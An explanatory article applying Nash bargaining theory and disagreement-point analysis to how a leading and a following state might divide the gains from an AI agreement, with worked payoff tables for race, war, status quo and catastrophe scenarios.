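# The no-deal outcome in bargaining between states over the gains from AI

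## What is a no-deal outcome, and what would states be bargaining over?

The no-deal outcome of a negotiation is what happens to the parties if they fail to agree. Bargaining theorists also call it the disagreement point or the threat point. It matters even when talks succeed, because a party that would do well without a deal can reject terms that a party with poor prospects would have to accept.

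Artificial intelligence (AI) may give states very large gains to divide. Suppose one state, the leader, is ahead in developing the most capable AI systems, and another, the follower, is some distance behind. In current debate the leader is usually the United States and the follower China. Suppose also that both would do better under an agreement that limited dangerous development and shared the benefits than if each went its own way. Many different agreements could achieve this, since both states might come out ahead whether the leader kept nine-tenths of the benefits or six-tenths. If the follower asks for more, the leader can answer that it would manage well enough without an agreement, and the follower can dispute how well. Each side therefore bases its claim to a share on what it believes would happen if the talks failed, which nobody will observe if they succeed.

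### What there is to divide

Income is the simplest gain to bargain over. If AI systems can do much of the work that people now do and also speed up research, the economies that use them will produce more, though nobody knows how much more. States can transfer income fairly easily, through direct payments, shared tax revenue or stakes in AI companies, and the follower receives each unit that the leader gives up.

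Access to AI models, and to the specialised chips that train and run them, is less straightforward to transfer than money. Chips are somewhat like money, because the leader cannot use a chip that goes to the follower. A model is more like a recipe. The leader can share a copy and keep the original, but it loses the advantage of being the only owner. It could instead keep the model at home and sell access as a service. The follower would presumably value this less than its own copy, because the leader could cut it off. The drawback of a copy for the leader is that it cannot take the copy back.

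Military and political control is the hardest gain to share. A leading state cannot give a rival half of its superiority, because the superiority disappears as the rival catches up. States can share control only indirectly, for example through inspection rights, vetoes or joint decisions about how to use an AI system.

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) study how two or more parties, which might be people, companies or states, can share an AI system that acts for all of them. The parties must settle how far it serves each one's interests. If they hold the same beliefs, an efficient system maximises a fixed weighted sum of their interests, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. If their beliefs differ, Critch and Russell prove that the weights in an efficient arrangement shift over time towards the party whose predictions turn out better. Suppose, for example, that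 Alice is 90% sure a cake is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, and each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. An even split gives each of them 20, but if Alice gets the whole cake when it is red and Bob gets it when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

Two states that disagree about where AI is heading could strike conditional bargains like this, and might agree to one even when they could not agree on a fixed division. But Critch and Russell assume that each party knows the other's beliefs and the exact policy the system will follow, which rival governments would struggle to establish. Their theorem also does not determine how much weight each party should have at the start, so the parties would have to bargain over that.

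All of these benefits belong to the total value of a deal. The gains from agreement are smaller. They equal the total value minus what the two states would have without a deal. If a leading state could build the same systems and earn the same income alone, that income is not part of the gains. The gains do include losses that the deal prevents, such as when it spares both states an expensive arms race or lowers the risk of an accident, even though no money changes hands.

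### Nash's bargaining problem

Most later work on the no-deal outcome starts from John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), which considers two parties who can cooperate in more than one way, such as two nations trading with each other. Nash describes each possible deal by two payoffs, numbers that express how much each party values the result. The no-deal payoffs are what the parties would receive if they did not cooperate at all. The parties may also agree to draw lots between two deals, so the payoffs have to reflect how each party feels about risk.

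The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that gives the largest product of the two parties' gains. Each party's gain is its payoff from the deal minus its no-deal payoff. If one party gains nothing, the product is zero, so the solution is never a deal that leaves one party exactly as well off as it would be with no deal.

Why multiply, when one could add the gains or pick the deal that most helps the worse-off party? Nash did not assume the product. He wrote down conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet and showed that only the product rule meets them all. The economist Alvin Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, lists four, one of which Nash had left partly implicit:

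- The parties do not settle on a deal if some other deal would be better for both.
- If the two parties are in identical positions, they receive identical payoffs.
- Measuring one party's payoffs in different units makes no difference to the deal.
- If the parties would choose a deal from a long list, they would still choose it from a shorter list that includes it.

Roth also proved that the first condition can be replaced by a weaker-looking one, which requires only that both parties do better than they would with no deal. The product rule still follows from this and the other three conditions.

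Theorists dispute the condition about shorter lists more than the others. In 1975, the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced it with a rule that depends on the most each party could hope to get. Under their rule, removing a party's best options from the list can hurt that party even if nobody would have chosen them. This dispute does not affect the simplest kind of bargain.

### Equal gains

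Suppose that the whole value of a deal can move between the parties one for one, as money does. Call the total value V, the leader's no-deal payoff *a* and the follower's *b*. The gains from agreement are then G = V − *a* − *b*. If the leader receives *x*, the follower receives V − *x*, and the product to maximise is

(*x* − *a*) × (V − *x* − *b*).

The two brackets always add up to G, whatever *x* is. So write the leader's gain as G/2 + *t* and the follower's as G/2 − *t*, where *t* is the amount by which the division departs from equal gains. Their product is G²/4 − *t*², which is largest when *t* is zero. Each state therefore receives its no-deal payoff plus half the gains from agreement:

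leader's share = *a* + G/2, follower's share = *b* + G/2.

Nash uses geometry to reach the same result, showing that parties who share a medium of exchange each make the same money profit. The formula holds only if G is positive, because there is nothing to divide if the two states would have at least as much without a deal as with one.

Substituting for G gives the leader a share of (V + *a* − *b*)/2. If V is fixed, the split depends only on the difference between the two no-deal payoffs. The leader gains half a unit in the agreement if its own no-deal payoff rises by one unit or the follower's falls by one unit. If both payoffs fall by the same amount, the split does not change.

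The one-half comes from the assumption that the parties are equally skilled bargainers. Without that assumption, according to Özgür Kıbrıs's *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (2008), each party receives a fraction of the gains equal to its bargaining weight, and the weights can be any numbers that add up to one. A state with a weight of 0.6 would receive its no-deal payoff plus 60% of G. Whatever the weights, each state receives its full no-deal payoff before the parties divide G.

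*Endogenous bargaining power*, by the economists Esteban and Sákovics, illustrates the formula with two siblings who dislike each other and inherit ten euros. They can agree on a division at no cost or go to court. The court would probably award seven euros to one and three to the other, but the first sibling's lawyer costs five and the second's costs two, so their no-deal payoffs are two euros and one euro. An agreement saves the seven euros in legal fees, which are the gains from agreement. Each sibling gets half of those gains, 3.5 euros, on top of the no-deal payoff, so they settle on 5.5 and 4.5. The product of their gains is 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25, compared with 3 × 4 = 12 if they split the ten euros evenly. Esteban and Sákovics note that the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule leads to the same division.

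Equal gains depend on having something like money to even things out. Nash's example is a swap between Bill and Jack, who own some small goods and have no cash. Under the product rule, the best exchange has Bill give up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. By the values in Nash's table, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, and no other swap gives a larger product. If they could use money, and one unit of value were worth one dollar to each, they would do better to give each item to whoever values it more. Bill would then keep his ball, raising the total gain from 17 to 18, and would pay Jack enough for each of them to gain 9.

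States bargaining over AI would be somewhere between these two situations. The income from AI is like cash. Chips and access to models are more like the pen and the knife, except that a model's value to its owner can depend on who else has it. Control over a military system may not change hands at all. The more of the value comes from control, the less a payment can compensate for an uneven division, and the more the equal-gains formula should be treated as only a first approximation.

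Attitudes to risk can also change the result. Kıbrıs models a candidate for European Union membership negotiating with the Union over the tariff the candidate may charge on imports from the Union. If both sides are indifferent to risk, they agree on a tariff halfway along the possible range. If the candidate is more cautious than the Union, it settles for a tariff a third of the way along. Similarly, two states with the same material prospects might receive different shares of the gains from AI because one is less willing to take risks.

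### Who decides what happens without a deal

In the siblings' case the no-deal payoffs are easy to work out because there is a court, but the division depends on what a lawsuit would cost. If litigation cost nothing, the siblings could expect seven and three without an agreement, and a settlement would give them the same division. If a long lawsuit used up the whole inheritance, each would expect nothing without an agreement, and they would split the inheritance evenly. The same formula applies in all three versions, so the siblings can't use it to work out which version is true.

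Nash treats the no-deal point as a given fact about the situation. In Kıbrıs's account, the researcher lists the possible agreements, determines what disagreement would mean, and then works out how each side values every outcome. In his accession example, the candidate keeps its old tariff and does not join if talks fail. A real negotiator would also ask whether the two sides might try again in five years. Kıbrıs points out that either party can bring about the no-deal outcome alone, by refusing, while every other outcome in the model needs the consent of both.

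Esteban and Sákovics object to leaving so much out. They say that in standard theory, somebody first reduces whatever would follow a breakdown to a single pair of payoffs, and the theorist then divides what is left, usually with no connection between the power that determined those payoffs and the shares of the remainder. They would instead apply the conflict to the remainder too. Once the siblings have secured two euros and one euro, seven remain in dispute, and a fight over those would again favour the stronger sibling. Repeating the argument until nothing remains gives 20/3 and 10/3 euros, the same two-to-one ratio as the lawsuit. Whether this is a better prediction than 5.5 and 4.5 depends on whether the parties would really fight again over each remainder. Both predictions require specifying first how the fight would go.

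In some relationships, it is not obvious what would happen without a deal. The economist Hannu Vartiainen (2007), in *Collective choice with endogenous reference outcome*, imagines two roommates negotiating house rules in the only available apartment in town. If they fail to agree, they will still live together and settle into some pattern of cooking and cleaning, but nobody can predict which one. Vartiainen notes that the usual bargaining solutions are sensitive to the disagreement point, the outcome assumed if talks fail, and that writers on arbitration typically do not explain why their chosen point is what would follow. He instead selects the settlement and the reference outcome together, using only the set of possible outcomes. This fills the mathematical gap, but the reference outcome follows from his axioms and does not predict how the roommates would behave.

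States are more like the roommates than like a buyer who can go to another shop. Esteban and Sákovics make a similar point when they remark that a country cannot choose its neighbours. Another problem with applying Nash's simplest model to AI is that he assumes neither party can affect the other's well-being without its consent, but two states competing to develop powerful AI can affect each other without consent every day.

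People who write about AI and international politics mean at least four different things by failed talks. In an unchecked capability race, both states develop AI as fast as they can with no agreed limits, and each ends up with whatever it can win. In war or sabotage, one state attacks the other, or its AI programme, because it will not accept falling behind. In a frozen status quo, the present distribution of models, chips and trade restrictions continues and nobody escalates. In a shared catastrophe, uncontrolled AI causes a disaster that harms every state, whoever built the system.

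A state's no-deal payoff can be an average of what it would have after a race, a war, a standstill and a catastrophe, weighted by how likely each one is. Nash's payoffs cover uncertain prospects as well as certain ones, and his example is a man who will receive either a Buick or a Cadillac on the toss of a coin. But Nash also assumes that each side knows the other's preferences in full, and two governments may disagree on all of these probabilities. They could then apply Nash's formula to the same deal and arrive at different shares, each believing that the other is asking for too much.

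## How much does the split change when the no-deal outcome changes?

Suppose that a leader and a follower can reach a deal worth 100 units in total, and that they can pass units between them as freely as money. Their no-deal payoffs depend on how the talks would fail. In a race, let the leader end up with 45 units and the follower with 15. In a war both lose more than they win, so that the leader is down 20 and the follower down 10. If the status quo freezes, the leader has 30 and the follower 20, and a shared catastrophe costs each of them 100. These numbers are illustrative and do not estimate anything about the United States or China. With equal bargaining weights, each state receives its no-deal payoff plus half the gains from agreement:

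| No-deal outcome | Leader's no-deal payoff | Follower's no-deal payoff | Gains from agreement | Leader's share | Follower's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 45 | 15 | 40 | 65 | 35 |
| War | −20 | −10 | 130 | 45 | 55 |
| Frozen status quo | 30 | 20 | 50 | 55 | 45 |
| Shared catastrophe | −100 | −100 | 300 | 50 | 50 |

The leader's share is always 50 plus half the difference between its no-deal payoff and the follower's. If the alternative to a deal is a race, the leader would be 30 units ahead, so it gets 65. If the alternative is a war, the leader would lose 10 units more than the follower, so it gets 45. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, so neither has a bargaining advantage and the leader gets 50. The leader therefore gets less from a deal that averts a war than from one that averts a catastrophe, even though it would lose five times as much in the catastrophe.

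The split changes less than the no-deal payoffs do. Between the best and worst cases, the leader's no-deal payoff varies by 145 units, but its share varies by only 20. An analyst who overestimates the leader's payoff from a race by 10 units will be wrong about its share by 5.

The lower the states' payoffs without a deal, the more they gain by agreeing. Each gains 20 units if the alternative is a race and 150 if it is a catastrophe. The size of this gain affects whether a deal is still worthwhile when enforcing it uses up resources. Suppose that inspections use up 45 units, leaving 55 to divide. Two racing states would have 60 between them without a deal, so no agreement could make both better off. The two states would still gain 5 units between them if the alternative were a frozen status quo, 85 if it were war, and 255 if it were a catastrophe.

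### Unequal bargaining weights

If the leader's bargaining weight is *w* instead of one half, and *a* and *b* are again the leader's and the follower's no-deal payoffs, the leader receives

100*w* + (1 − *w*)*a* − *wb*.

The table below shows the leader's share for three values of *w*.

| No-deal outcome | Leader's weight 0.4 | Leader's weight 0.5 | Leader's weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 61 | 65 | 69 |
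| War | 32 | 45 | 58 |
| Frozen status quo | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Shared catastrophe | 20 | 50 | 80 |

A catastrophe that hits both states equally leads to equal shares only if their weights are also equal. Otherwise it magnifies the effect of the unequal weights, because avoiding it gives the states 300 units to divide. Each additional 0.01 of weight is worth 3 units to the leader when the alternative is a catastrophe and 0.4 units when it is a race. With a weight of 0.6, the leader gets more from a deal when the alternative is a catastrophe than when it is a race the leader expects to win. If its weight were above two-thirds, its share would exceed 100, and the follower would have to give up some of its existing wealth as well as all the benefits of the deal.

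So it matters a great deal where the weights come from. According to *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games* (2009), the economist Ehud Kalai obtained them in 1977 by dropping Nash's condition that parties in identical positions receive identical payoffs. Kalai also showed that a bargain with unequal weights is equivalent to an ordinary Nash bargain among more people. For example, giving the leader a weight of 0.6 is equivalent to having three bargainers with the leader's payoffs and two with the follower's, because multiplying the five gains together counts the leader's gain three times and the follower's twice. This explains what a weight does mathematically, but not why a state would have a particular weight.

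Esteban and Sákovics do offer an explanation. They want the power that decides a conflict to decide the rest of the division too. When a conflict always gives each party a fixed fraction of whatever is in dispute, their solution is the same as Nash's with weights proportional to the no-deal payoffs. A race that leaves the leader with 45 and the other state with 15 would then give the leader a weight of 0.75 and a share of 75, ten more than in the first table. The frozen status quo would give it a weight of 0.6 and a share of 60.

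Their model does not cover negative payoffs, so it does not directly apply to the other two cases. But it assumes that the parties have no source of power apart from the conflict itself. On that assumption, a catastrophe that strikes both states equally gives the leader no reason to expect more than half. To get an 80/20 split, the leader would need another advantage that remains even when both states face ruin, such as more patience or better negotiators.

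### When a loss hurts more than an equal gain helps

The difference rule also assumes that a unit is worth the same to a state however well or badly it is doing. But a government might mind losing 100 units much more than it would enjoy gaining 100. Economists call this curved utility, and it makes the level of the no-deal payoffs matter even if the bargaining weights are equal.

Suppose the leader still counts every unit equally but the follower is cautious. Let the follower's payoff be √(units + 200), so that each additional unit is worth a little less than the one before. If a catastrophe would cost each state 100 units, the follower's no-deal payoff is √100 = 10. An even split would give the follower √250 ≈ 15.81, a gain of 5.81, and the leader a gain of 150. The product of these gains is about 872. If the leader instead takes 64.3 units and the follower 35.7, the gains are 164.3 and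 5.35, and their product is about 879. This is the largest possible product, so Nash's rule now gives the leader about 64 units instead of 50.

The same calculation gives the leader about 65 units if the alternative is a race, 47 if it is war and 55 if it is a frozen status quo. These are close to the shares in the first table. If the alternative is a race, for example, the follower is choosing between 15 units and about 35, and the square root is nearly a straight line over that range. In the catastrophe case the range is −100 to 36, so the square root's curvature affects the split much more.

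The leader can take advantage of the follower's caution only if it knows the follower is cautious. In one version of Kıbrıs's tariff negotiation, the candidate country and the European Union each choose how cautious to appear, and each does better by acting indifferent to risk, whatever the other does. A follower that dreads a catastrophe would similarly have reason to appear calm about it, if the leader would believe the act.

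The difference rule can also fail when payments are limited. The rule depends on a straight frontier, meaning that among the deals where neither party can gain without the other losing, each unit one party gives up goes to the other. But a state cannot pay more than it has. van Damme and Lang (2022), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, show that limited budgets can bend the frontier even when both parties value money in the same way.

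### Does a better fallback always help?

On a curved frontier, an extra unit in the leader's no-deal payoff may add more or less than half a unit to its payoff in the deal, but the direction of the effect is more dependable. Thomson (1987) proved in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point* that if one party's no-deal payoff rises while everything else stays the same, the best-known bargaining rules move the settlement in that party's favour. Bossert reports that the proof covers Nash's rule, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and the equal-gains rule, which gives every party the same gain over its no-deal payoff. The conclusion that a better fallback helps a state therefore doesn't require all of Nash's conditions.

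Thomson also considered a stronger requirement, that the party whose no-deal payoff rises should be the only one to gain. The usual rules can violate it when there are three parties, but not when there are two, because a move from one efficient deal to another cannot benefit both. Suppose that the leader has an ally that receives a free copy of every benefit the leader gets, as it might if the leader shared its AI models. If all three no-deal payoffs are zero, Nash's rule gives the follower about 33 units, and the leader and the ally about 67 each. If the leader's no-deal payoff rises to 20, the follower gets about 29, and the leader and the ally about 71 each. The ally gains about four units even though its own no-deal payoff is still zero.

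States might also change the no-deal outcome by agreeing in stages, since an interim deal that would survive the collapse of further talks becomes the new fallback. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) considers the condition that the settlement should stay the same if the no-deal point moves part of the way towards it. The difference rule meets this condition. From the race payoffs of 45 and 15, it gives a final split of 65/35, and an interim deal that takes the states halfway, to 55 and 25, leaves that split unchanged. An interim deal that gave them 50 and 30 would also distribute 20 units, but it would narrow the difference between them from 30 to 20, so the final split would be 60/40. A leader that was generous in an early agreement would therefore also get less in the next one.

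### When nobody knows which outcome would follow

A government that breaks off talks does not get to choose a row from the table. Suppose that both states put the probability of a race at 50%, war at 10%, a frozen status quo at 20% and a shared catastrophe at 20%. The leader's no-deal payoff is then

0.5 × 45 + 0.1 × (−20) + 0.2 × 30 + 0.2 × (−100) = 6.5.

The same calculation gives the follower a no-deal payoff of −9.5 units. The leader's is 16 units higher, so the leader gets 58 units and the follower 42. The gains from agreement are 103 units, more than twice what they would be if both were certain of a race.

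With equal bargaining weights, a higher risk of catastrophe moves the split towards the middle. If the probability of catastrophe doubles to 40% and the probabilities of the other three outcomes shrink in proportion, the leader's no-deal payoff falls to about −20 and the split moves from 58/42 to 56/44. If the leader's bargaining weight is 0.6, the same change raises its share from about 68 to about 71. Two governments could therefore agree on how likely a catastrophe is and still disagree on which of them the risk helps in the negotiations, if they disagree about the bargaining weights.

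With a straight frontier, the two states can expect the same split whether they settle now, using these average payoffs, or wait until it is clearer what would happen without a deal. Averaging the four splits in the first table with the same probabilities also gives the leader 58.

Chun and Thomson (1990), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, study bargaining in which the parties know what deals are possible but not where they would end up without one. Bossert and Peters (1999), in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, explain that one condition from this work, disagreement point concavity, requires every party to like settling immediately, on the basis of expected payoffs, at least as much as waiting for the uncertainty to clear. Kıbrıs lists Chun and Thomson's results among the proofs that single out the equal-gains rule.

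The equal-gains rule satisfies the condition. Under that rule, each possible no-deal outcome leads to a settlement in which the two parties gain equally, so their average gains are also equal. They could get these average gains today by agreeing to draw lots between the settlements, so any equal-gains settlement they reach today must be at least as good for both.

Nash's rule does not always pass this test once the frontier is curved. If the follower is cautious, as in the square-root example, the lottery gives the leader about 61 units instead of 58. A 20% chance of losing 100 units worries the follower more than the average suggests, and it would regard the whole lottery as no better than a certain loss of 13. The leader expects slightly more from settling now (61.30 units) than from waiting (61.26), while the follower slightly prefers to wait. The difference is tiny here, but it shows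 that Nash's rule cannot guarantee that both states will want an early agreement.

The equal-gains rule does guarantee this, but Kıbrıs points out that it treats the parties' payoffs as comparable, so measuring one party's payoffs in different units changes the deal. This is not much of a problem when the only benefit is money, but it would be much harder to compare how much relief from the fear of war is worth to Washington and to Beijing. *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) characterises a wider family of rules for this setting that includes both Nash's rule and the equal-gains rule, so uncertainty about the no-deal outcome does not by itself settle which of the two is better.

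Bossert and Peters consider parties who cannot average over the no-deal outcomes because they have no probabilities, and who instead judge an uncertain deal by the smallest gain it might bring them. In the first table the smallest gain is 20 units, when the alternative is a race. They prove that a rule is efficient for such parties only if the parties never disagree about which no-deal outcome makes the deal more valuable. If one party gains more when the alternative is war than when it is a race, the other must not gain less. The difference rule meets this condition because it always gives the two states equal gains. If the parties instead judge the deal by the largest gain it might bring, no rule is efficient.

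### When each state keeps its no-deal payoff secret

All these calculations assume that each state knows the other's no-deal payoff. Suppose instead that the follower would get either 15 or 35 units in a race, and only the follower knows which. The leader would get 45 in either case. Under the difference rule, the follower should receive 35 units if its no-deal payoff is 15 and 45 if it is 35. But a follower with the lower payoff would claim to have the higher one, and the leader, knowing this, would have no reason to offer more because of the claim.

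van Damme and Lang prove a general version of this point. They assume that the frontier is straight, that everyone knows a deal would be better than no deal, and that any combination of the two parties' possible no-deal payoffs might turn out to be the true one. If the parties are always to reach an efficient deal, what each of them expects to receive cannot depend on its no-deal payoff at all. In the example, a fixed split of 60/40 would work, because it is better than a race for both states whichever kind of follower the leader is facing.

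The result holds even when one party's payoff is usually high when the other's is low, so that each party's own payoff gives it some evidence about whether the other is telling the truth. It can fail if the two payoffs are so closely tied that each party can work out the other's from its own, and it does not extend to three or more parties with correlated payoffs.

The follower can make its claim credible only if making it has a downside. Suppose that a follower claiming good prospects gets 45 units but has to accept a one-in-three chance that the talks collapse. A follower with poor prospects would then expect two-thirds of 45 plus a third of 15, which is 35, the same as it would get by being honest. A follower with good prospects would expect about 42, so it would accept the risk. However, it would then end up in a race a third of the time, even though both sides would have preferred a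 deal.

van Damme and Lang doubt that such arrangements would last. Once the talks had collapsed, both states would know that a deal was still possible and would want to start again. If the follower expects this, the risk of collapse no longer discourages it from bluffing. The difference rule therefore works best when each state can check what the other says about its prospects, for example because both can see how many advanced chips the other has and how capable its AI systems are.

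## Is the no-deal outcome an unchecked capability race?

If the talks fail, no authority can make either state slow down, and each will do what it thinks serves it best. Many people expect both states to develop AI as fast as they can. A state that held back alone would give its rival a better chance of winning and would still face much of the danger from whatever the rival built. If this is right, the split of the gains in a deal depends mainly on how likely each state is to win the race and how much winning is worth.

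### Why each state would keep building

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model the race as a game between two identical countries. One of them will eventually develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The country that gets there first receives a payoff, A. The other can adopt the technology afterwards, so it also receives a payoff, B, which is smaller than A.

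Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates and puts less effort into reducing risk. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other is first with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*, which stands for the risk of catastrophe.

Suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and *x* is 0.25. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 75%, which is worth 0.25 × 80 = 20. The table shows a country's expected payoff for a low and a high value of *c*.

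| The country's pace | Its rival's pace | Payoff if *c* = 10 | Payoff if *c* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 70 | 50 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 30 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 30 | 10 |

When *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both accelerate and each gets 50 instead of the 60 that mutual restraint would give. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 30, a country does best to stay at the baseline if its rival does, so mutual restraint can last. But if its rival accelerates, it still does best to accelerate, because it bears the cost of 30 either way and holding back would only lower its chance of winning.

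In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, which is like the case where *c* is 30. They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. These assumptions might lead the United States to race, but Katzke and Futerman argue that under them a race would raise the risks of great-power war, loss of control of the AI and damage to liberal democracy, so states should prefer to cooperate.

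These two diagnoses differ on whether a treaty could hold without enforcement, but much less on what would happen if talks failed. In a prisoner's dilemma both countries race, while in a trust dilemma they might race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. A failed negotiation is unlikely to have made them more trusting, so a race can be the no-deal outcome even if both governments think it very dangerous.

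This conclusion depends on the assumption that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that dropping this assumption could change the countries' strategies. If acceleration by a second country added enough to the risk, a country might hold back even when its rival accelerated.

In another version of the model, the countries choose their pace repeatedly until one of them develops AGI, and they earn income from AI in the meantime. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, and mutual restraint earns more in the meantime than mutual acceleration, the threat of permanent retaliation can keep both countries at the baseline pace without a treaty. This works only if each country can see what the other is doing. A race is therefore a more plausible no-deal outcome if governments believe AGI is close.

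### What a race is worth to each state

Aarne and Petrie offer a way to put numbers on the no-deal payoffs. Their report, Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, is about a proposed processor on AI chips that would let states verify how others use them. In an appendix, they ask when two states would keep to an agreement that relies on it. Their model has four quantities:

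- U(C) is the value to each state of an agreement that keeps the balance of power roughly as it is. They set it to 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe.
- P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, such as a loss of control over AI or a destructive war.
- P(W | D) is the probability that a state wins the race if it is the first to break the agreement.

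Losing the race and a catastrophe are both worth zero. A state that breaks the agreement expects a payoff of U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D), where U(W) is the value of winning, P(doom) is the probability of catastrophe, and P(W | D) is the probability of winning after breaking the agreement. It keeps to the agreement if this payoff is less than 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a U(W) of at most 1.5 and a P(doom) of at least 10%. U(W) would be somewhere between 2 and 10 if states valued territory and other resources in proportion to their size, and near 1 if they mostly wanted to keep what they have. The P(doom) figure starts from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie go higher because the survey estimates also cover cases where states cooperate. With these values, a state would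 need a better than 74% chance of winning to gain by breaking the agreement.

They also write that if P(doom) is above 1/U(W), an agreement is stable whatever the chance of winning. But their inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U(W), which equals 1/U(W) only when U(W) is 2. When U(W) is 1.5, the correct threshold is one-third, but theirs is two-thirds. When U(W) is above 2, their threshold is too low.

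The same formula applies to the decision to join, except that the leader is more likely to win. A leader with an 80% chance expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from a race, so it refuses an equal agreement worth 1. The follower expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27 and would sign.

The leader's refusal does not rule out a deal on other terms. An agreement is worth 2 to the two states combined and a race is worth 1.35, so agreeing gains them 0.65. If the states can transfer value one for one, Nash's rule gives each its race payoff plus half of that gain, which is 1.08 + 0.325 = 1.405 for the leader and 0.27 + 0.325 = 0.595 for the follower. On the scale of the 100-unit example, the leader gets about 70 units, compared with 65 in the earlier race case. Aarne and Petrie also expect an uneven deal here, and suggest that the follower could offer concessions to bring the leader in.

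If the risk of catastrophe is 20%, the leader's payoff from a race falls to 0.96, so the leader would prefer an equal agreement to a race. But it could still hold out for more than an equal share, because the higher risk also lowers the follower's payoff, to 0.24. Nash's rule would give the leader 1.36, only 0.045 less than before. The leader's chance of winning affects the split more, as the table shows.

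| Assumptions (winning is worth 1.5) | Leader's no-deal payoff | Follower's no-deal payoff | Leader's share | Follower's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader 80% likely to win, 10% risk | 1.08 | 0.27 | 1.405 | 0.595 |
| Leader 80% likely to win, 20% risk | 0.96 | 0.24 | 1.36 | 0.64 |
| Leader 60% likely to win, 10% risk | 0.81 | 0.54 | 1.135 | 0.865 |
| As in the first row, but losing is worth 0.3 | 1.134 | 0.486 | 1.324 | 0.676 |

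The last row concerns what Aarne and Petrie call one of the model's most important limitations. They value defeat by a rival at zero, the same as nuclear war or the loss of everything to a misaligned AI, but they think states would actually prefer being conquered by other humans to being destroyed by AI. They point out that this preference could make racing more tempting. It also helps the follower in bargaining. Valuing defeat at 0.3, an arbitrary figure chosen for illustration, raises both states' payoffs from a race, but it raises the follower's more because the follower is more likely to lose.

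The assumption of one-for-one transfers is another weak point. If winning everything is worth only 1.5 times as much as an equal balance, then extra resources matter less to a state the more it already has, and the leader would have to take a lot from the follower to become slightly better off. Suppose a state's payoff is 1.5 × (its share of resources)^0.585, which gives 1 for half of the resources and 1.5 for all of them. Nash's rule then gives the leader a payoff of about 1.29 and the follower about 0.63, which requires the leader to hold about 78% of the resources.

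If U(W), the value of winning, is more than about 2.2 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, the two states together expect more than 2 from a race, so they cannot divide a deal worth 2 in a way that both would accept.

Aarne and Petrie mention further simplifications. In their model, states either cooperate fully or defect fully, although a real government might refuse a single inspection or quietly look for flaws in the monitoring hardware. The risk of catastrophe does not depend on how far ahead the winner is, although a state certain to win could use some of its lead to make its AI safer. The model also leaves out the possibility that a rival sabotages the leader's projects.

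The race could also be worse after an agreement collapses than before it was made. If the agreement had relied only on verification, states would still have large stocks of unrestricted chips, which they could immediately use for the dangerous methods they had agreed to avoid. A state might therefore have a lower no-deal payoff when deciding whether to leave an agreement than when deciding whether to join.

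### When a state would rather pause

In the May 2026 preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, most of them philosophers, argue that self-interest does not always lead to a race, because a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest. They consider a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which either races or pauses.

In the model, a state that wins safely gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. Each state loses C if a superintelligence is uncontrolled, and C can be greater than 1 because extinction would be worse than coming second. Pausing carries no risk, while a state that races and wins causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, a figure Roussel and colleagues base on expert surveys.

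If both states race or both pause, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the size of its lead and σ measures uncertainty about whether and how superintelligence can be built. As σ grows, this probability approaches 1/2. Racing while the other state pauses has the same effect on a state's chances as adding 0.15 to its lead.

They work out how large C must be before a state prefers to pause. If *q* is the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, a state pauses in response to a pause when

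C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × *q* − 1,

and it pauses even if the rival races when

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × *q* − 1.

Suppose that the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1, as in one of their main cases. The formulas then give these thresholds for C:

| | Evenly matched states | Frontrunner 80% likely to win | Laggard 20% likely to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if the rival pauses | 1.59 | 0.04 | 3.14 |
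| Pauses even if the rival races | 8.86 | 2.95 | 14.78 |

Evenly matched states both race if a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, a world Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. If it would be between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, each state pauses only if it expects the other to, which they call Trust. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does, which they call Safe Harmony.

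When the frontrunner has an 80% chance of winning, both states race if C is below 2.95. If C is between 2.95 and 3.14, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it, an outcome called Subversion. If C is above 3.14, both pause.

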